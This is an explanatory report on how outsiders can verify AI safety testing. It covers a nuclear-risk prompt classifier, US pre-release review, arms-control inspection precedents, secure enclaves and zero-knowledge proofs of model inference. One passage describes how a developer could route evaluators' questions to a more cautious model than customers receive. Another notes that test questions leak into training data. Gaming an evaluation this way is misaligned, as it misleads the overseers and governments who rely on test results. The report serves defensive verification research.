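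| What it gave the other side | A list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, example prompts, and feedback on the results | Claude for testing, and the classifier's scores on invented prompts |

Anthropic turned the list of warning signs into a classifier. It then used the NNSA's examples to generate hundreds of prompts, some concerning and some harmless. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

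In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were therefore missed concerning prompts, which were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of the total. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were concerning and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

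No false alarms in 81 attempts is encouraging, but the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 81. Even a 1% error rate could matter in practice, because a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics would produce 10,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attempts to build a weapon.

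Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, including some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

The project is incomplete as verification. The NNSA judged the labels, but Anthropic ran the classifier and reported the scores, and the announcement does not describe any NNSA check of the version running on real traffic. Outsiders can see the percentages but not the list of warning signs or the prompts. The list can also contain only what the NNSA was willing to share, so it would omit any route to a weapon that was too secret to hint at.

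Still, both sides got a working safeguard from material they were willing to share. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The approach would be harder to apply to hacking tests, because a realistic question may describe an unpatched flaw in someone's software.

### What a foreign government or rival learns from a pass

The executive order provides only for a decision on whether a model is covered, and does not create a pass mark. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, expects that companies could be allowed to advertise that a model had completed the 30-day review. Customers and foreign officials would probably treat that as a pass.

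How much a pass is worth depends on how good the test is. Suppose a share *p* of models have a dangerous ability, and the test detects it with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *ps*).

If one model in five is dangerous and the test catches 95% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 1%. If the test catches only half, the chance is still about 11%. A foreign government that doesn't know what share of dangerous models the test catches can't tell how much a pass lowers the risk. It also doesn't know what the NSA counts as dangerous, or whether the company fixed anything during the review.

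It may also doubt the tester's motives. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect the NSA of wanting to use a model's hacking ability instead of limiting it. The official might learn more from a long delay or restriction than from a pass, since either would suggest that the model is unusually good at hacking.

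A rival company in the United States learns little more, although it has seen the rules if it attended the August meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about being shut out. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies. Without published results, no company can tell whether the government held a competitor to the same threshold.

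Allies can share some test results. UK AISI gave its American counterpart results in the summer of 2024, and the two institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. But Kimi K3 is open-weight, so the institutes did not need its developer's permission.

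Sharing a classified result about a closed American model would normally require the US government's permission and, under the nondisclosure terms the order calls for, perhaps the company's too. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Britain's best alternative is to run its own tests. Transformer notes that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. An ally can trust such findings without relying on the NSA, but testing requires access to the models, and the June order against Anthropic showed how quickly the US government can cut off foreign users.

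### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A neutral checker should have no other dispute with the company it checks. The US government has had a serious dispute with Anthropic since early 2026, when the company insisted on keeping some contractual limits on how the government could use its models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic wanted assurances about autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

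On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

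The California court ruled for Anthropic in August. It called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation it reviewed was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of essential military software keeps control over lawful uses of it.

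On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also held that the law did not require malice by the company, and saw no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation.

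On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Some of the court's reasons would worry any developer that submits a model for testing. At a hearing in May, one judge called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In its ruling, the court also cited Claude's supposed refusals of government requests as evidence of risk, though Anthropic had since resolved them. A refusal that counts as a success in a safety test can be a defect to a military customer, and the Pentagon is involved in both testing and buying because it includes the NSA.

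No public evidence shows that the dispute has influenced a test result, but it has plausibly affected the testers. Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal from CAISI partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The government also treated two developers differently in June. It forced Anthropic's models offline, while OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. The security evidence may have justified the difference, but outsiders can't rule out favouritism while that evidence is secret.

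### The questions critics want answered

Few critics want the government to publish the test itself. De Mooy accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical detail should be classified, but wants the government to answer five questions:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
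4. How can a developer challenge a decision?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

The government could answer all five without revealing any test questions. Export controls are a precedent. For decades, the United States published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government might publish a computing threshold as a first screen. De Mooy warns that this threshold would need to be combined with tests of dangerous abilities, because later fine-tuning can make a model much more capable with little extra computing.

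The third question has commercial consequences too. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had early access by August, without any published criteria for choosing them. A hospital or bank left off the list would have to use older tools than its better-connected competitors to defend itself against attackers.

The five senators asked for much of the same information and asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* had already objected to early plans for a working group limited to government and industry. The research institute also wanted monitoring to continue after release, when people use a model in ways that laboratory tests may not cover.

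Regularly publishing unclassified results would be the most useful change for verification. De Mooy suggests annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, plus prompt notice of any restriction and the reason for it. These figures would let a rival or foreign government see whether every developer went through the same process, but not whether the tests were good.

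Ted Budd, a Republican senator, proposed a way to provide some evidence on that second point. In a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible while the NSA continued its classified work. Other governments could then repeat CAISI's public tests and compare the scores with their own. Outsiders would still find it hard to explain a large gap between a model's public results and the NSA's decision about it, but they would know the gap existed.

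## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

Government testers and AI developers each hold secrets they won't show the other. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have faced a similar problem since the 1960s. They have developed rules on what an inspector may see and repeat, as well as devices meant to confirm a fact about a weapon without revealing its design.

### Trade secrets in nuclear plants

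The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 1968 inspection rules, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), require it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency must ask for as little design information as it can. Inspectors may pass a secret only to the agency's director general and to colleagues who need it for their work. The agency may publish a summary list of what it inspects, but needs the consent of its board and every state directly concerned to publish more.

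During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would cost their industries money and expose their secrets, while the nuclear powers would avoid both problems. The United States therefore offered to accept inspections of its own civilian plants. The State Department's analysis of the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* calls this offer critical to getting countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

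A promise of confidentiality doesn't always satisfy the host country. In April 2004, Brazil stopped IAEA inspectors from seeing many of the centrifuges at its new uranium enrichment plant in Resende. Brazil said the centrifuges' unusual design, with two magnetic bearings instead of one, gave it a commercial advantage (Squassoni and Fite, *Brazil as Litmus Test*). The IAEA wanted a better view to make sure nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005). In October, Brazil showed inspectors the pipes and valves but kept other parts behind panels.

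Under a compromise reached later that year, Brazil could cover the bearings in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts. The IAEA planned extra surveillance at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the centrifuges. An inspector who can measure everything entering and leaving a machine has less need to see the machine itself. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* objected that a screen could hide a connection to an undeclared supply of uranium, which those measurements would miss. Brazil's concession in October was therefore more valuable than it may have seemed, because seeing the pipes would help to rule out such a connection.

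### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of a violation. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars citizens of either country from the inspection team. The host must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival at the border.

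The host and the inspectors then negotiate what the team will see, a procedure called managed access. The host may take measures to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. For example, it may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or what they break down into, are present
- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter, instead of entering them all.

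In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is irrelevant to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to provide another way to settle the concern. The inspectors must not look for clearly irrelevant information or keep any they collect by mistake.

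The host's duty to offer other evidence is the part most worth copying for AI. Under a similar duty, when Anthropic redacted the evidence for METR's conclusions on research speed, it would have had to offer another way to check them.

Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory" 23 years after the convention took effect. Inspectors have far more experience with routine visits to industrial plants that governments have declared, where there is usually no accusation to settle.

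### What a 1967 test revealed

Inspecting a nuclear warhead is harder because the object itself is secret. In 1967 the United States ran an exercise, Field Test 34, to find out how many secrets Soviet inspectors would learn if they watched American warheads being dismantled. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), 26 American inspectors examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes, with four levels of access.

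| What inspectors could do with each weapon | Classified facts revealed in the whole exercise | Correct judgements of real or fake |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh it from the outside | 34 | 48% |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 41 | 68% |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 60 | 75% |
| Also study X-ray images | 112 | 80% |

Inspectors with the least access did worse than if they had called every weapon real, which would have been right about 56% of the time. Those with the most access still got one judgement in five wrong, and their level of access exposed more than three times as many secrets as the lowest. The organisers had not tried to protect the secrets. They thought a specially built facility could hide most of them, but they expected such tight restrictions to leave inspectors with very little confidence.

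The organisers also rigged some of the laboratory tests of uranium and plutonium, for example by remotely changing an instrument's reading. Inspectors detected seven of the 187 attempts, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or laboratory staff made mistakes. An inspector who relies on the host's instruments can therefore be wrong even with full access to the results.

### The information barrier

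From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to inspect plutonium from dismantled warheads, including intact warhead parts. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) explains that every measurement method they considered could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore designed an information barrier, a closed device that measures an object, compares the results with agreed values and shows only whether the object passed or failed.

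Their device checked three things:

1. whether the object contained plutonium
2. whether it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is typical of weapons
3. whether the plutonium weighed more than an agreed minimum.

Suppose the agreed minimum is 2 kg and a warhead part contains 4 kg. The device detects the radiation, calculates the mass and shows a pass. The inspector learns that the part contains more than 2 kg, but not how much more.

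The host feared that a measuring device built or altered by inspectors could secretly store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors feared that a device built by the host would pass any item it measured. Precautions against one danger tended to make the other worse. The host wanted to build the device and keep it in the country, which gave the host more opportunity to rig the results. The inspectors wanted to open and examine the device, which might contain secrets after a measurement.

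The three parties found partial solutions. Inspectors would test the device on plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail, and the device would shut down if anyone opened it. The host could also build several copies, so that the IAEA could take some away to examine and seal the rest until it needed them. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, said the agency's most challenging task was confirming that the device was genuine. Cliff and colleagues report that this was still unresolved when the project ended. The parties also hadn't settled what would happen if an object failed.

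Politics stopped the project before anyone could use the device in a real inspection. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* reports that the two countries were close to a model agreement by late 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. The political conditions for arms control are no better now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026) summarises a US official's statement that presented the expiry as a reason to move beyond older approaches to arms control.

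The UK and Norway later built a simpler information barrier from ordinary commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to swap parts and then check them for alterations. The device showed its result as a green or red light and immediately deleted its data. The two countries designed it to detect radioactive cobalt in a mock weapon, so it did not have to handle real warhead secrets.

A pass also proves rather little. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the agreed values knows exactly how to get around them. In the example above, the host could remove 1.9 kg of the 4 kg of plutonium and still pass.

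### The zero-knowledge warhead protocol

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers proposed a way to verify warheads without measuring the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a warhead presented for inspection is identical to a reference warhead. The inspectors might choose the reference themselves from missiles in service, which are unlikely to carry fakes.

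A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a row of detectors. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons, so the detectors' counts would form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host adds a secret number of counts to each detector in advance.

Suppose that a detector would record 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and that a genuine warhead lets 640 through. The host secretly preloads the detector with 360 counts, so after the test it shows about 640 + 360 = 1,000. The host chooses the preloads for the other detectors in the same way, so they all show about 1,000, and the inspector never learns how many neutrons the warhead let through to each one.

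Neutrons arrive at random, so the total varies by about √1,000, or 32, from one test to the next. This variation must not reveal anything either. If the host added exactly 360 counts every time, only the 640 would vary, and the total would typically vary by √640, or about 25. An inspector who saw enough tests could then work out the secret number from the variation. To prevent this, the host uses neutrons to preload the detectors, so the 360 varies too.

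Suppose the host presents a fake that lets 740 neutrons through. With the preload of 360, the total is about 1,100, roughly three times the typical variation above 1,000. The host could instead preload 260 counts for the fake, which would bring its total back to 1,000. To prevent this, the host must prepare every set of detectors before the inspector randomly chooses which set to use with which warhead.

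A host with one reference warhead and one fake might prepare a set of detectors for each. Half the time, the inspector's choice matches the host's plan and the fake passes. Otherwise, the detectors show 1,100 for the fake and 900 for the reference. Each repeat of the test with new detectors and new random choices halves the fake's chance of passing every round, leaving it at about 3% after five rounds. Preparing both sets in the same way wouldn't help the host, because either the fake or the reference would always give the wrong total.

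A host that cheats also risks revealing its secrets, because a mismatch produces an uneven pattern that contains information about the objects. An honest host avoids this risk if it prepares the detectors correctly.

Testing more warheads at once makes cheating harder. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated the host's best chance of getting away with it in one test. If there are *n* warheads including the reference, and a mismatch goes unnoticed with probability *β*, that chance is at most

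1 ÷ *n* + *β*(1 − 1 ÷ *n*).

With ten warheads, a host with nine fakes has a 10% chance that the one set of detectors matching the reference is used on the reference. If that doesn't happen, the host succeeds only if the inspector misses the mismatch. If the inspector misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's total chance of success is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19%. A second independent test would reduce that to about 4%.

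Philippe and colleagues also tested the idea physically, using blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors had no electronics that either side could bug or rig. Each total came to about 1,200 bubbles.

When the inspected object matched the reference, the readings from the seven detectors varied only randomly around the expected total. The test clearly detected three of the four fakes: one with its blocks reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel block and one missing a steel block. The fourth had an aluminium block in place of a steel one, and a genuine object would produce a result at least as unusual as this fake's about 1.3% of the time. The team therefore recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for differences this small.

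The experiment showed that the method works in principle, but it used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The protocol also depends on the reference being genuine. If the host passed off a fake as the reference, identical fakes would pass every test.

### Lessons for AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec thought the agency's system works because it compares what governments report with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news reports and trade data. Of the three tools discussed in detail, Krawec judged an AI version of the agency's database of public information the most feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Confidential lists of the hardware in data centres were judged the least feasible for now, because they would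 need an international body with the power to demand them.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo, 2026) draws a lesson closer to the information barrier: the parties should agree on a few narrow claims and check only those, while developers keep their model weights and training data secret. One such claim might be that certain chips are running a finished model, not training a new one. Amodo develops verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in this approach, but the Trilateral Initiative supports its point that the parties must first decide exactly what they need to know.

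A developer could also seal all its test logs before an evaluator randomly picks which ones to open, so that the developer couldn't prepare only those. Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models use the same principle in software.

Model weights are harder to account for than uranium because anyone with access to them can copy them. If someone steals a kilogram of uranium, inspectors can find that the stock is a kilogram short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. An inspector could examine every declared copy, or watch the developer delete them, without knowing whether others exist.

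Software also changes much faster than factories. A 108-hour wait is tolerable at a chemical plant because production equipment is hard to remove, chemicals leave traces, and inspectors monitor the exits and may search vehicles leaving the site. An AI developer could replace a model or restore a missing safeguard within hours, without anything leaving the building. Checkers would therefore need records made continuously by a system that the developer can't alter. Nuclear inspections are a closer precedent for inspecting data centres, since thousands of chips are much harder to move or hide than software.

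Finally, many of AI developers' promises concern their conduct. A neutron detector can help show that two warheads are identical, but no instrument can measure whether a manager ignored a warning or a safety team had enough time to finish its tests. Managed access could protect some secrets in a company's records, but hiding part of an email exchange may change its meaning, so inspectors would sometimes have to read the whole exchange.

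## Proving what was tested with secure hardware and cryptography

Someone who tests an AI model over the internet only sends text and gets text back, whereas a warhead inspector can watch the object on the test bench. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the remote tester can't tell which model wrote the reply, whether the company compressed that model more than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. Because of this identity problem, a developer that wanted a good safety score could route an evaluator's questions to a more cautious version than its customers get, and the replies alone might never reveal it.

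Evaluators also need to protect their test questions, which pass through the developer's computers and may end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. An evaluator could keep its questions private by running a copy of the model on its own machines, but Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

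As early as 2020, a report by OpenAI and outside co-authors recommended secure hardware and audit trails as ways to check developers' claims.

### Signed statements

A company's word is the easiest evidence to obtain of which model was tested. In its review of four companies, METR relied on their word that it was testing their best internal models. METR found that none of these models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. This is a weak check on the companies' statements, since a company that released a far stronger model soon afterwards would have had to explain when it finished training that model.

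A false statement is riskier for a company if the wording is precise. A company could argue about whether "our most capable model" includes a model that is still in training, or one that is better only at writing code. It has much less room to argue if the statement gives the date, identifies the exact model and lists anything newer that staff could use. If a named executive signs the statement, that person's reputation depends on it, and a prosecutor can later compare it with the company's records.

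Employees who know the truth also make it riskier for a developer to lie. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, alongside audits, software and hardware, because it lets staff credibly confirm or contradict their employer's claims.

But an honest signer can be wrong, because an executive is unlikely to know which of several saved versions of a model a server loaded on a particular morning and has to rely on engineers who may have mixed them up.

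### Model fingerprints

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single parameter of a model gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, so a company can publish it safely.

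Publishing a model's cryptographic fingerprint is nearly enough to prove what was tested if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download the file, compute its fingerprint and test it. The fingerprint of a closed model is much less useful on its own, because the company could publish the fingerprint of one model and run another. A component that outsiders trust has to compute the fingerprint on the machine where the model runs.

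Fingerprints also can't show whether a change to a model is trivial or dangerous. Companies often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which changes the fingerprint even if the behaviour hardly changes. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) suggest compressing the model inside a secure enclave, which then signs a statement linking the old fingerprint to the new one. The statement proves where the smaller model came from, but not that the two models behave alike. In their tests, a compressed Llama model answered 51.4% of a set of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, although some other settings also differed.

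### How an enclave signs a test result

A secure enclave hides its data from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so a cloud company that examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

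Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, wants to show the Japanese government that its closed model rarely helps people to make pathogens. A British evaluator has 400 secret questions on the subject. The test could go as follows:

1. Larkfield and the evaluator agree on a test program, which will put the questions to the model, grade the answers and release only the score. They publish its source code.
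2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. As the enclave starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the test program.
3. The chip signs a report containing these fingerprints, a new public encryption key, and a random number that each party has just supplied. The random numbers show that the report is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
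4. Each party builds the software from the published source, computes the fingerprints it should have, and compares them with the report. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
5. Larkfield encrypts its weights with the enclave's key, and the evaluator does the same with its questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
6. The enclave computes the fingerprint of the model, say 7c41…, and that of the questions, say e09b…. It then runs the test and finds six harmful answers out of 400, or 1.5%.
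7. The enclave signs a statement containing the fingerprints of the model, questions and program together with the score. It then deletes everything and shuts down.

A Japanese official can check the signature without contacting Larkfield or the evaluator. The official then knows that model 7c41… scored 1.5% on question set e09b…, but not whether Larkfield's customers get that model. To prove that they do, Larkfield must also serve the model from enclaves. Each session would begin with a signed report of the model's fingerprint, and each reply could carry a signature linking it to the model and its test result. Schnabl and colleagues' design includes this last stage, which also protects an honest company that deploys the wrong version by accident.

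| Party | What it keeps secret | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | The model's weights | The score |
| The evaluator | The questions, and the model's answers to them | The score |
| The Japanese government | Nothing | The score and the fingerprints |

Even a score can reveal something about the model. If Larkfield could repeat the test with one question removed, the change in the score would show how the model had done on that question. If the program released the model's answers, the evaluator could also try to learn about the model by choosing particular questions. The parties therefore have to agree on how many tests to run and how much detail to release.

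Step 1 requires each side to approve all the code, but the software that runs a commercial model is itself a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer hide parts of its code, while the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't either.

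### Trials with stand-ins and with real secrets

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried the procedure with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* how they ran it on an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip to support enclaves. The trial put neither side's secrets at risk, because it used the small public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

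The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing the test together, reading the code and approving it. Participants asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which tells users that a connection is secure without showing them the certificates behind it. The pilot also let the evaluator see the model's design, which a commercial developer would not accept.

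The prototype for *Attestable Audits* gives a better idea of computing costs. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave with no graphics chip. They compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter to make it fit, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks.

| Set-up | Words or word pieces (tokens) per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
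|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| The same number of processor cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip without an enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10% but more than doubled the cost, mainly because the team had to rent a larger machine. The lack of a graphics chip raised the cost far more, and the test cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the graphics chip. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ratio between the second and third rows, which leaves out the cost of the enclave.) Enclaves on graphics chips avoid most of this extra cost. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5% for the H100, though that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip.

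The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google does not publish, running on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts that no model had processed before. These prompts came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could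 not see the weights.

This was a real advance on GPT-2 and five rows of data, but it fell short of the Larkfield example. The evaluators could not inspect all the code. AVERI accepted this because rewriting Google's software so that its hidden parts used only approved operations would have taken too much engineering. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact build because it includes private signing keys. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so a signature from the enclave could at most show what the model had answered, not that the grades were right. The technical report doesn't give any scores.

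The evaluators also had to trust Google a great deal. Enclaves are meant for customers who distrust the cloud company, and Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* says that its service protects code and data even from Google. In this trial, though, AVERI was hiding its questions from Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud, and operated the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, and Trask and colleagues disclose the weakness, but an evaluator that distrusted Google would want the enclave to run in someone else's cloud and a different service to verify it.

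Model size is another obstacle. Flash-Lite is the smallest and cheapest model in a family that Google released in 2025. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many chips, which would have to exchange encrypted data without revealing the model's design through the timing of their messages. Trask and colleagues name clusters of this kind as the next step. They still see human work as the main bottleneck, because each trial needs legal agreements and a code review. A standard contract and a test program that many developers had already approved would save more time than a faster chip. NIST is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

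### Zero-knowledge proofs about models

A zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the warhead protocol, can establish the same link between a model and its answer without a special chip. It proves that the model with a given published fingerprint produced a specific answer to a specific question.

The method works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer multiplies the tables

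A = (1 2 / 3 4) and B = (5 6 / 7 8),

where the slash separates the rows, and says that the product is C = (19 22 / 43 51). The last number should be 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies B by them to get 28 and 38. Multiplying A by those gives 104 and 236. If C is right, multiplying it by 2 and 3 must give the same pair, but it gives 104 and 239, so the checker knows there is an error without having multiplied A by B. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes several thousand times fewer steps than the full multiplication.

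An unlucky choice of random numbers could let the error through, but with billions of possible values the chance is tiny. A real proof uses more elaborate versions of this check to cover every step of the model. The developer commits to the weights and intermediate results before the random numbers are chosen, so it can't tailor a false calculation to them. To keep the weights secret, the developer mixes random values into everything it reveals. Solberg calculates that a false proof in the *Sable* system would pass about once in 10³¹ attempts.

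Until recently, such proofs were too slow for anything but small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The largest models zkLLM covered had 13 billion parameters. *Sable* covers Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. On one graphics chip, it proves a question and answer totalling 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. A test with 500 such questions would cost $32 and take about 13 hours. Proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it.

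*Sable* does not hide the weights, however. Each proof reveals a little about them, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. Fewer than 40 tests of 500 questions each would produce that many. *Sable* is therefore suitable for open-weight models, but for closed models only if the developer trusts the auditor who receives the proofs.

The largest model in such a system so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes, proves the model's answers while keeping its weights secret. When processing 24 texts together, one H100 handles about 111 tokens per second, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds of the chip's time. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, each text costs less than one cent. Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes, which is small enough to send over the internet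 but much larger than the answer.

By default, though, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after the text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, but a test of whether a model will explain how to make a poison needs the whole reply. FlashProve can also check a whole reply, but by a looser standard, and a reply that the company cut short would still pass. *Sable* proves every token, including where the reply ends. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) addresses hidden-weight proofs of full replies, including reasoning that the customer doesn't see.

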